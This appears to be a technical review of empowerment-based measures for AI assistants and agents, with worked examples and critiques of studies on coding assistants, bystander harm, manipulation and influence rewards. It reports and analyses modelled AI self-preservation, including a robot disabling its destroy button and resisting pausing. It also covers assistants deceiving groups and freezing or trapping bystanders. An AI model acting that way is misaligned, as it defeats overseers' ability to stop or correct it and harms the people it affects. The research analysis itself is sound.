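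Song and colleagues also tested whether EELMA can pick out important actions. In a version of the shopping administration site without automatic login, GPT-4o found the password and logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. EELMA's average estimate was 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid details were off by at least 0.094 bits on average, about a third of the average for valid ones. The difference is still clear, which makes the method promising for finding moments when an agent gains access to more of a system. To be useful for monitoring, it would also have to give low values for most ordinary actions, which this comparison doesn't test.

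### Capability without named goals

EELMA never uses the goals or rewards in its calculation, but the transcripts come from agents that had goals. Those goals affect the result, because they are a major reason why an agent acts differently in the same state. Suppose an agent stands at a junction with two one-way exits. Its empowerment is 1 bit, but its effective empowerment depends on what it has to do there:

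| Goal | Agent | Success rate | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the left exit | Always goes left | 100% | 0 bits |
| Always the left exit | Picks an exit at random | 50% | 1 bit |
| Left or right, equally often | Goes to the correct exit | 100% | 1 bit |
| Left or right, equally often | Picks an exit at random | 50% | 1 bit |

The first row describes an agent with high reward and low effective empowerment, such as a program that handles every refund correctly by the same fixed routine. Such an agent may be highly reliable, and it may also be capable of many things its current task never requires. Low effective empowerment is therefore no evidence that an agent is harmless or incapable.

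With varied goals, the competent agent and the random one still score the same. Over longer tasks, the random agent's later moves would obscure the effect of its earlier ones, so the competent agent would usually score higher. This probably explains some of the correlations that Song and colleagues found, but the effect requires goals varied enough to make competent agents act differently.

Hidden goals can also create apparent influence. Suppose a web agent types the name of the page it wants into a broken search box, then reaches the page by clicking links. The typed name predicts where the agent ends up, so an estimator without access to the goal counts the typing as influence. But if somebody had changed the typed name and the agent had clicked the same links, it would have reached the same page. The hidden goal drives both the typing and the result, as C's coin drives the actions of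 two agents who copy it. Empowerment avoids this error because its definition requires interventions on the actions.

Song and colleagues support their hypothesis with a theorem adapted from earlier work on assistants. According to the theorem, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward in the limit of a very long horizon. The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state, that it chooses better actions more often, and that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, whereas most real tasks reward only a few. Even where these assumptions hold, the theorem only rules out high effective empowerment with low reward, so it is consistent with the reliable agent at the junction.

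Despite these problems, the measure can help compare agents that work on the same wide range of tasks, if they succeed often enough that their actions are not just varied mistakes. The measure also partly reflects the goals in the prompts, so a report should describe those goals along with the result.

### Estimating potential from recorded behaviour

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, use records of what an agent or others did to try to estimate what that agent could do. They warn that estimates based on an agent's current policy can be a very weak lower bound on its potential. They therefore train a new policy, rather than measuring the one behind the records, and give it a fixed number of "skills", each a different way of acting. They measure empowerment as the mutual information between a randomly chosen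 skill and a later state.

The new policy can't be run in the environment, so the method calculates where each skill would lead by linking recorded steps. If one record shows how to get from a hall to a staircase and another shows how to get from the staircase to a roof, the method can infer that a skill could lead from the hall to the roof. Training then makes the skills lead to states that are as different as possible. The trained policy's effective empowerment is the estimate of the agent's potential.

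Garg and colleagues report that earlier estimators, including a version of EELMA adapted to continuous actions, worked poorly when they had only recorded data. Their own method gave higher estimates in states that offered more varied futures, and these estimates improved exploration in simulated tasks where the agent had to reach a goal. They have not applied the method to text, where both actions and states are much harder to represent.

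With 16 equally likely skills, the method's estimate can't exceed 4 bits. Training also penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones, because the records contain little information about where other actions lead. If nobody in the records pressed a particular button, the estimate can't include the effect of pressing it.

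## How an assistant changes other people's empowerment

An agent that acts in a shared world also changes what others can do. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv extended the loop of acting and sensing to several agents and studied the effect of coordination among them. One agent's empowerment can rise together with another's or at the other's expense.

Suppose A and C share a room in which each can reach four places, so each has 2 bits of empowerment. If A opens a door to four more places, both have log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If A then stays in the doorway so that C can't pass, A keeps its 3 bits and C drops back to 2.

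Agents can also reduce each other's empowerment without blocking any actions, because one agent's unpredictable moves act as noise in another's channel, as C's coin did earlier. Suppose A and C each press one of two buttons, and both can see a lamp that lights up if they choose different buttons. If both choose at random, neither has any control over the lamp. If they agree to take turns, with one pressing a fixed button while the other chooses, each has 1 bit of empowerment in every second round.

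Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) found the same effect in continuous worlds in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*. They extended the Gaussian approximation so that noise can depend on the state, including the presence of other agents. In the earlier example (g = 1, P = 3, N = 1), an agent had 1 bit of empowerment. If an erratic neighbour adds noise of variance 2, this falls to ½ log₂ (1 + 3/3) = 0.5 bits. Agents that maximised their own empowerment therefore avoided collisions with others they couldn't predict, although nobody had given them that goal.

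A robot can also protect someone else's empowerment. Salge and Polani (2017) proposed this in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. A robot that keeps a person's empowerment high has a reason to keep that person alive and uninjured, since Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. The robot doesn't need to explicitly understand human language or conventions, and the same principle applies to robots with very different bodies.

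Salge and Polani support the proposal with proof-of-principle scenarios, which show that it can work but not how often it would work. The earlier objection that many worthwhile goals use up options also applies here, because a robot that always maximised its owner's empowerment would object to the owner signing a long lease or getting married.

### Training an assistant on someone else's empowerment

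Most ways of training an assistant require information about what the person wants, such as ratings of its behaviour or guesses about the person's goal. An assistant trained to increase the person's empowerment doesn't need this information. If boxes block two of the four roads at a crossroads, clearing them raises a traveller's empowerment from 1 bit to 2 and lets the traveller take whichever road they want. But if the assistant has time to clear only one road, it will choose one that leads to many places over the one that leads to the traveller's home, even if the traveller wants to go home.

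*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes two earlier methods, both developed mainly in grid worlds and simple video games. Yuqing Du and colleagues' AvE algorithm (2020) estimates a person's empowerment from random rollouts, which are simulated futures with randomly chosen actions. Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) replaced capacity with effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does, and learned it with a contrastive estimator. Their method scales to larger problems, but a traveller who always takes the same road has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, no matter how many other roads the assistant clears.

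### Suggesting only predictable code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to programming. Coding assistants often begin with a useful suggestion and then continue into a large block that solves the wrong problem, which the programmer has to repair. The researchers' method, called Empower, teaches an assistant to complete only the predictable part:

1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
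2. Go through the text after the cut token by token. For each token, a language model gives the probability p, and its surprise is log₂ (1/p).
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total surprise stays below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the next seven tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.4, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. The first three have a total surprise of 0.147 bits, and the fourth raises it to 1.469. With a threshold of 0.32, which the researchers used in their simulations, the assistant learns to suggest three tokens. With a threshold of 4, which they used in their study with people, it learns to suggest six.

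The training data came from 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution, correct or not, by the language model Gemma 3 27B. The assistant model, before training, supplied the probabilities. Its input included the program so far but not the problem, so it couldn't use the programmer's goal to predict the text.

The connection with empowerment is the upper bound on effective empowerment from the previous section, here with the next token as the person's action:

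I(next token; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

If the next token is easy to predict, the entropy on the right is low, so the person gives up little influence by letting the assistant type it. The method estimates this entropy from the surprisal of the one token that came next. The estimate is rough because an unusual token can follow text that is normally easy to continue.

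### The study with 18 programmers

The researchers compared two assistants, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other had no Empower training and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each of the 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, first for up to 25 minutes without help and then for up to 15 minutes with each assistant. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which order was used.

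| | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78 percent is 14 of the 18 participants. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.24). Seventeen ranked Empower as the assistant whose work they had to delete less often, which is the clearest result.

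The acceptance rate was 31 percent higher with Empower, but Empower made 38 percent fewer suggestions, so participants accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and about 21 from the other assistant. The p-value for the difference in acceptance rates is 0.0002, close to the result of treating all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. Suggestions to the same person are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that p-value implies.

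The study measured preferences and editing, and its results don't include whether participants solved the problems faster or more often. Participants had also already worked on the same problem without help. The study is therefore evidence that people find this assistant less annoying, but not that it gives them more control over what they produce.

### The simulated programmers

The researchers measured success by having a language model play the programmer on 554 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. In each of up to 50 rounds, the programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote at most ten tokens of its own. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The "fine-tuned" assistant learned to produce the next 20 tokens of a program, however predictable they were.

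| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Fine-tuned, 20 tokens | Untrained, 10-token limit | Untrained, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
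| Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 27B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |

Empower did best in all six combinations. It also scored highest on a metric that gives a solution less credit when the programmer had to read or write more tokens.

The paper's summary reports an average increase of 192 percent over a fine-tuned baseline, but its detailed results don't support that figure. The increases over the assistant trained to produce 20 tokens range from 31 to 191 percent and average 107 percent. That assistant is a weak baseline, since with Llama 3.3 as the programmer it did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Empower's advantage over the best alternative in each row ranges from 10 to 151 percent. The comparison also doesn't include a simulated programmer working alone, so it doesn't show how much any of the assistants helped.

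### Empowerment or stopping early

Short suggestions alone don't explain the result, and where an assistant stops seems to matter more than how soon it stops. When Llama 3.3 acted as the programmer, it accepted 53.7 percent of suggestions from an untrained Llama 3.1 limited to ten tokens and 31.7 percent of Empower's, but it solved far fewer problems with the untrained model.

But stopping where the text becomes hard to predict is sensible even if the goal isn't empowerment. An assistant designed only to get its suggestions accepted should also stop when its confidence drops. A useful control would be an untrained assistant that stops as soon as the total surprisal, measured by its own predictions, passes the threshold. If it did as well as Empower, the benefit would come from the stopping rule rather than the training.

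The mathematics doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. If the later text contains the whole program, including the token just typed, a reader can see what that token was. The bound is then exact, and effective empowerment equals unpredictability. An unusual variable name counts as much as an unusual algorithm, although only the algorithm changes what the program can do.

Under this rule, the assistant can also make choices that matter to the programmer. Suppose 95 percent of programmers sort a list in ascending order at a certain point, and the rest in descending order. The word "ascending" has a surprise of only 0.074 bits, so the assistant learns to fill it in. The effective empowerment of this choice is at most 0.286 bits, but its capacity is 1 bit, because the programmer could choose either order. The 5 percent who want descending order have to notice the suggestion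 and reject it.

The experiments therefore support designing an assistant to stop when it is unsure, and empowerment is one possible justification for that design. To test empowerment itself, one could compare this assistant with a second one trained to leave the programmer the choices that most affect what the finished program does, even when those choices are predictable.

### The cost to a bystander

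Helping one person can take options away from another. A scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for everyone else to meet. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in 5-by-5 grid worlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal, which moves elsewhere when they reach it. The assistant learns to help only the user.

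Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with a reference assistant that acts at random. Empowerment depends on how much the bystander's actions influence where they end up, not just on which places they might reach. Someone in a lift that only another person can operate may visit every floor, but their actions don't affect which floor they reach.

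To estimate a person's empowerment, the researchers simulate three steps many times for each of the person's possible first actions. Everyone else moves at random throughout, and the person moves at random after the first action. The estimate is the mutual information between the person's first action and final position. In a one-step version, suppose a bystander can stay put or move in four directions. With no obstacles, the five equally likely actions lead to five different cells, which gives 2.32 bits. If boxes block two directions, three of the actions leave the bystander in the same cell, and the estimate falls to 1.37 bits.

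The assistant also moves at random in these simulations, so the estimate reflects boxes that the assistant has already moved, but not what it would do next. An assistant that waited by an exit and blocked it only when the bystander approached could look almost harmless.

The researchers trained assistants with four sets of abilities and two objectives on randomly generated layouts. The table shows the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

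| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps the user reach an inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any decrease, however small, so an assistant whose effect on the bystander was equally likely to be slightly positive or slightly negative would score about 50 percent. Most of these percentages are therefore weak evidence of systematic harm. The layouts are also unusual, because the generator surrounds the user with boxes and keeps the remaining ones off the bystander's path, which gives the user much to gain and the bystander much to lose.

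The difference between the two objectives is better evidence. It is statistically significant for the two most capable assistants (p < 0.01), so harm to the bystander depends on the assistant's objective and not just on the layout. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to remove it. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment already assumes the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to do this.

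The reference assistant may also contribute to the low value of 27 percent. If it chooses among all its actions at random, it sometimes freezes the bystander as well. A trained assistant that never freezes the bystander would look beneficial by comparison, even if the bystander would have been better off with no assistant.

In the layouts with the greatest losses, one assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another moved boxes to create a narrow passage and stayed in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The third case resembles neglect more than interference, but it counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would occasionally have moved the box.

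Yang and colleagues also prove a general condition for such harm. Suppose that, compared with the reference, the assistant makes four extra moves that help the user and each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits. If its other moves restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 4 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits overall. The theorem gives a lower bound on the loss, but it can't predict when an assistant will choose such moves.

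The researchers tried to fix this by training the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

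This disadvantages the person the assistant is supposed to serve, and somebody has to decide how much of that is acceptable. The remedy also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as the number of bystanders grows. Another weakness of a plain sum is that it stays the same if the user gains 1 bit of empowerment and the bystander loses 1 bit, even if that leaves the bystander with none.

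### A measure based on goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) argues that channel capacity is the wrong quantity to protect. It measures how many outcomes a person can distinguish and bring about, whether or not the person might want them. It assumes that people make the best possible use of their actions. It also doesn't specify how to combine several people's empowerment.

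Their alternative starts with a list of goals that a person might have. The assistant doesn't need to know which of them the person actually has, but it needs a model of how the person would behave when pursuing each one. For every goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it, reduced if it takes a long time. The person's power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1 so that one reliable option counts for more than two unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2.

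Suppose a lamp can turn red or green, the two possible goals are to see one colour or the other, and we ignore delays. With ζ = 2, the values are:

| Situation | C for each colour | Power I | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button reliably produces one colour | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, but the person presses the wrong button one time in five | 0.8 | 0.356 bits | 1 bit |
| The colour is random whichever button the person presses | 0.5 | −1 bit | 0 bits |

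In the second row, the capacity doesn't reflect the person's mistakes because its source is the button they press. If the source is instead the person's intention, the mistakes become noise and the capacity falls to 0.278 bits. The objection about mistakes therefore applies to the usual definition of empowerment, but not to every measure based on capacity.

The objection about goals is harder to answer within information theory. If a machine stamps a different serial number on its product for each of 1,000 buttons, its user has almost 10 bits of empowerment, though hardly anyone cares about the number. The new measure can leave such differences out, but only if someone writes a sensible list of goals. If the list contains ten colours of car and only one entry for being healthy, the colours dominate the result. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than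 others, and offer a version that treats every possible state of the world as a goal. This removes the arbitrary list, but differences such as the serial numbers count again.

### Combining the power of several people

To combine individual values, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how strongly the measure protects those with the least power. Suppose a user and a bystander have 2 bits each and ξ = 1. Then P = −log₂ (0.25 + 0.25) = 1 bit. If an assistant gives the user 1 more bit and takes 1 from the bystander, the plain sum is unchanged, but P falls to −log₂ (0.125 + 0.5) = 0.678 bits. Even if the user's power grew without limit, P would never get back to 1 bit.

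With ξ = 3, if one person loses their only bit, no gain to seven other people with 1 bit each could compensate for it. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may seem extreme and defend it as a form of minimal individual rights. It would protect the trapped bystander in Yang and colleagues' grid world, but it could also rule out a change that greatly helps many people and slightly harms one.

Two further steps combine P over time and over uncertain futures, again giving extra weight to bad moments and bad outcomes. The assistant then chooses actions with higher long-term value more often, but doesn't always choose the one with the highest. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to full maximisation because any formula will miss some aspects of power, and a strict maximiser would exploit the gaps.

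The formulas are based on axioms, such as the requirement that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one increases the total. The proofs show that few formulas satisfy these axioms, but not that the axioms are right. The discounted probability C was chosen partly because it is the simplest option that fits.

### What the new objective predicts

An assistant that maximised capacity would offer people as many options as possible, but Heitzig and Potham predict that theirs would offer fewer, because people choose less accurately from long menus. In their model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has six options and gives the person 1.09 bits of power, compared with 0.63 bits for two options and 0.65 for twenty.

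The assistant should also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person who wants one of two actions gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent. If the assistant obeys at once, C is 0.891. If it asks for confirmation once and starts again whenever the answers differ, C rises to 0.964. Asking twice lowers C to 0.958, because the extra delay and the additional chances for the person to answer wrongly outweigh the benefit.

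Heitzig and Potham similarly derive that the assistant would commit in advance to how it will respond, so that people can plan around it. They suggest without formal analysis that it would also follow social norms and usually divide resources equally. The support for all these predictions is theoretical. The proofs cover very small models, mostly with one person whose behaviour the assistant describes correctly, and Heitzig and Potham leave tests of the method to a companion paper. The prediction about menus would be easy to test by varying the number of options people have and measuring how often they get what they want.

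Some of the assistant's predicted behaviors are less welcome. It might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. For example, it might persuade each person in a group that the others will cooperate. It might also resist being switched off. In one model, a robot that can enable or disable its pause and destroy buttons usually disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help.

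Under this objective, the more people depend on an assistant, the stronger its reason to prevent them from pausing it. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a person has 100 bits of power with a robot's help and 90 without it. They find that the robot allows pausing if the chance of a pause in each step is below about 1 in 11. However, their calculation raises the number of bits to a power, whereas their definition of P puts the bits in the exponent. Under that definition, with the parameters for inequality between people and over time both set to 1, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If the robot's help were worth only 1 bit, the robot would always prefer keeping the pause button to disabling both.

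## What the measures say about influence on another's choices

An assistant can change what a person does without changing what the person could do. Suppose a person goes through one of four doors in every round. Each door leads to a different room, and the person wants each room equally often. They know where the doors lead, so without an adviser they use each door in a quarter of rounds. Now one of four advisers arrives:

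- The rewirer gives no advice but changes the doors, so that doors 1 and 3 lead to room 1, and doors 2 and 4 lead to room 2. The person doesn't notice and chooses as before.
- The constant adviser always recommends door 1, and the person always obeys.
- The random adviser recommends a door at random, and the person always obeys.
- The truthful adviser names the door to the room the person wants, and the person goes through it.

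The first three columns of values measure the person's influence on which room they enter. The last column measures the dependence between the advice and the door they choose. All values are in bits.

| Adviser | Capacity | Effective empowerment, advice not in the state | Effective empowerment, advice in the state | Shared by advice and choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Rewirer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
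| Constant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Truthful | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The rewirer leaves the person only two reachable rooms, so capacity falls from 2 bits to 1. The other advisers do not change the doors, so capacity stays at 2 bits even if the person always follows their advice. Training an assistant only to protect a person's capacity would therefore not discourage it from always recommending door 1.

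The information shared by advice and choice has a different limitation. The constant adviser completely determines the person's choice, but neither the advice nor the choice varies, so they share 0 bits. Advice from the random adviser and from the truthful adviser each shares 2 bits with the choice, although the random adviser ignores what the person wants and the truthful adviser serves it. Transfer entropy between adviser and person has the same values because the rounds are independent, and total correlation does because there are only two agents.

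The rewirer's 0 bits apply only to the choice of door. If the rewirer tossed a coin in each round to decide whether to rewire the doors, the coin toss would share 0 bits with the choice of door and 0.311 bits with the room the person enters. We therefore have to specify whether we are measuring influence on a choice or on its result.

### Is the advice part of the state?

Yang and colleagues define effective empowerment for a given starting state. If the state describes only the doors, a person with the random adviser has 2 bits, because their choice varies and determines the room. If the state also includes the advice they have just heard, only one choice remains possible, so their moves add nothing to what the advice already determines, and effective empowerment is 0. The same is true with the truthful adviser.

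Yang and colleagues' formal definition also includes people's goals in the state. Under it, a person with no adviser who always goes straight to the room they want has 0 bits too, although nobody has influenced them. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by simulating random moves. In the door example, this method gives the same values as capacity, so it would not detect the constant adviser.

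Information flow, which is measured by setting the advice from outside, does detect the constant adviser's influence. If an experimenter picks the recommendation at random and the person still obeys, the flow from advice to choice is 2 bits. With the truthful adviser, the flow depends on why the person's choice matched the advice. If the person would have gone to the right door anyway, they ignore the random recommendations and the flow is 0. In that case, the 2 bits in the original record came from the person's wishes, which determined both the advice and the choice. If the person instead trusts the adviser completely, the flow is 2 bits, the same as for the other two advisers.

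### Adding what the person wants

Recording which room the person wants before they hear the advice helps distinguish the random adviser from the truthful one. The sources are the advice and the room the person wants, and the target is their choice of door. All 2 bits are unique to the advice with the random adviser, but redundant with the truthful one, because the advice and the wish then give the same information. A wish recorded afterwards would be less useful, because the adviser may have changed it.

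We also need to know what would have happened without the adviser. Suppose the doors switch rooms at random in every round and only the adviser knows the arrangement. Without advice, the person has to guess and finds the room they want a quarter of the time. With the truthful adviser, they find it every time. But now the wish alone doesn't determine the door, so the 2 bits are unique to the advice, just as with the random adviser. We can tell the two advisers apart only by comparing the room the person enters with the room they wanted.

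| Situation | Reaches the wanted room | Information shared by wish and room | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser, person knows the doors | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| No adviser, person doesn't know the doors | 25% | 0 | −2 bits |
| Rewirer | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Constant adviser | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Random adviser | 25% | 0 | −2 bits |
| Truthful adviser | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits |

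The last column uses the measure of power proposed by Heitzig and Potham, with each of the four rooms as a possible goal, an exponent of 2 and no delays. With the constant adviser, the person always reaches room 1 when it is the goal and never reaches any other goal, so their power is log₂ (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0 bits. With the random adviser, the person reaches each goal with a probability of 0.25, so their power is log₂ (4 × 0.0625) = −2 bits. Their power is lower with the random adviser because the exponent gives more weight to reliable options. With an exponent of 1, it would be 0 bits with either adviser.

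Heitzig and Potham prove that with an exponent of 1 and one goal for each outcome, a person who always chooses the best action has at least as much power as capacity. An obedient person doesn't always choose the best action, so their power can be 0 bits while their capacity is still 2 bits.

The table also shows that the value of honest advice depends on what the person already knows. The truthful adviser adds 4 bits of power for someone who doesn't know the doors and none for someone who does.

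The form of the advice also affects capacity. When the doors keep switching, a person who doesn't know where any of them lead has a capacity of 0 bits. Telling them the door to one room raises it to 1 bit, because they can choose between that room and a random other one. A map of all four doors raises it to 2 bits. Both kinds of help get the person to the room they want, but only the map lets them change their mind without asking again.

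### Truth and manipulation

None of these measures depends on whether the adviser's statements are true. Suppose room 3 is flooded in half of all rounds. One adviser always reports its condition correctly, and another always says the opposite. With either adviser, a person who wants room 3 enters it if told it is dry and goes elsewhere if told it is flooded. In each case, the adviser's statement shares 1 bit of information with the person's choice.

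Adding the room's actual condition to the calculation doesn't distinguish the advisers, because each one's statements share 1 bit with that too. Mutual information depends on how well the statements predict the facts, and a consistent liar's statements predict them as well as an honest adviser's. To tell the two apart, someone has to compare what the statements mean with the condition of the room.

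An adviser can also mislead without saying anything false, by mentioning only the faults of rooms 2, 3 and 4. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. It treats deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case. Under these definitions, an honest mistake is not deception, even if it leads the person to the same choice as a lie would.

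*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) considers four possible elements of a definition, and each has its difficulties:

- Incentives: a system can behave manipulatively without any incentive to do so. Even a randomly initialised one could, though this is extremely unlikely.
- Intent: a definition that requires it needs a way to measure it, while a definition that leaves it out may cover too much.
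- Covertness: it is probably necessary for manipulation, and reducing it should help however we define the term.
- Harm: a definition that includes it has to say what counts as harm to the person.

Covertness seems the easiest of the four elements to test. A researcher could tell half the participants what the adviser is trying to achieve and see whether they still follow the advice. But a record of advice and choices contains none of the four, so no calculation on it can distinguish informing from manipulating.

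### Rewarding agents for their influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned influence into something for artificial agents to pursue. In addition to its reward from the game, agent A earns an influence reward for affecting agent B's next action:

reward = D( p(b|a,s) ‖ Σ p(a′|s) p(b|a′,s) )

Here s is B's situation, including its memory. The left side of the divergence gives B's action probabilities after the action A took. The right side is a counterfactual average of B's probabilities after each action A could have taken, weighted by how often A takes that action in this situation. If several agents respond to A, the measure is the sum of their values.

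When the random adviser recommends door 3, the person takes it with probability 1, compared with 0.25 in the counterfactual average, so the reward is log₂ (1/0.25) = 2 bits. The constant adviser gets zero reward because the counterfactual average gives all the weight to its recommendation to take door 1. Jaques and colleagues show that the average reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions in a given situation, so it also fails to detect constant influence. Weighting all four recommendations equally would give the constant adviser 2 bits, but that requires knowing how the person would respond to advice they have never received.

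Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games in which five agents earn points by collecting apples. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In *Harvest*, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too quickly. The table shows the agents' combined final reward.

| Training method | *Cleanup* | *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 89 | 485 |
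| Penalty for unequal rewards (earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence predicted by a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three influence methods did better than training on the game reward alone. Only one beat the earlier method in *Cleanup*, and the other two beat it in *Harvest*. The earlier method lets agents see one another's rewards, which the influence methods don't require. The results come from the best settings found in a search, with five runs each.

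In one *Cleanup* run, an agent learned to move only when it was going to an apple, so agents that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movements that some had appeared. In a separate test, one agent could free another from a box or collect apples. It opened the box in 88 percent of runs with the influence reward and in none without it.

These forms of influence are helpful, but the formula doesn't require influence to help. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others without cooperating. For instance, agents in both games can fine one another 50 points, and an agent that changes its route to avoid a fine has also been influenced. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards an agent for its effect on other agents' next states instead of their actions. The paper says this lets the agent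 "take control of other interested agents". Such a reward could also cover the rewirer, who changes where people end up but not what they choose.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influencing another agent through messages is safer than doing so through actions. The listener learns only from the game's reward and can ignore messages, so it should respond only to useful ones. As evidence, they found that agents who were influenced more also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. These correlations were calculated across 100 combinations of settings and random starting points, so training that went well overall could have raised both influence and reward.

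The argument also depends on repeated contact. An agent that keeps lying loses its influence once listeners learn to ignore it, but Jaques and colleagues note that this protection may fail in one-off encounters. It also fails if the listener never finds out that the advice was bad. A person who follows the random adviser into a room they didn't want notices at once, but someone who takes bad financial advice may not notice for years.

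### One side's influence is the other's responsiveness

Abel and colleagues define plasticity as the reverse of empowerment. It measures the influence an agent receives. When two agents observe only each other's actions, one agent's plasticity equals the other's empowerment. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can place, so she has more empowerment and Bob has more potential to respond to her.

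Plasticity can describe actual or potential influence, depending on the set of environments considered. If the set contains only the constant adviser, the obedient person's plasticity is 0 bits. If it contains every possible adviser, their plasticity is 2 bits per round, because they would follow any recommendation. Someone who always goes through the door they had already chosen has a plasticity of 0 bits in both cases. The second calculation therefore measures how susceptible a person is to influence, even if the record shows none.

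Actual plasticity can be zero even when the advice varies. Suppose an adviser recommends doors 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a fixed rotation, and the person always obeys. Pooled over many rounds, advice and choice share 2 bits. But Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is zero in any deterministic environment, since the observations could not have been different. By this measure, advice fixed entirely in advance has no influence, even on someone who always follows it.

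A person with no plasticity couldn't learn, so high plasticity is not a weakness in itself. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system counts as an agent only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. They illustrate the trade-off between the two with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, a coin toss sets the light whatever the mouse does. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so a mouse that stays there learns nothing about the coin. Similarly, an adviser who only repeats a person's opinions is fully under that person's control and can't tell them anything new.

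Plasticity doesn't distinguish learning from being deceived, because in both cases observations change what someone does. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures the effect of observations on an agent's internal state instead of on its actions. This could register a change in belief before it affects any choice, but it would still need a separate check of whether the new belief is true.

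### Measuring changed choices directly

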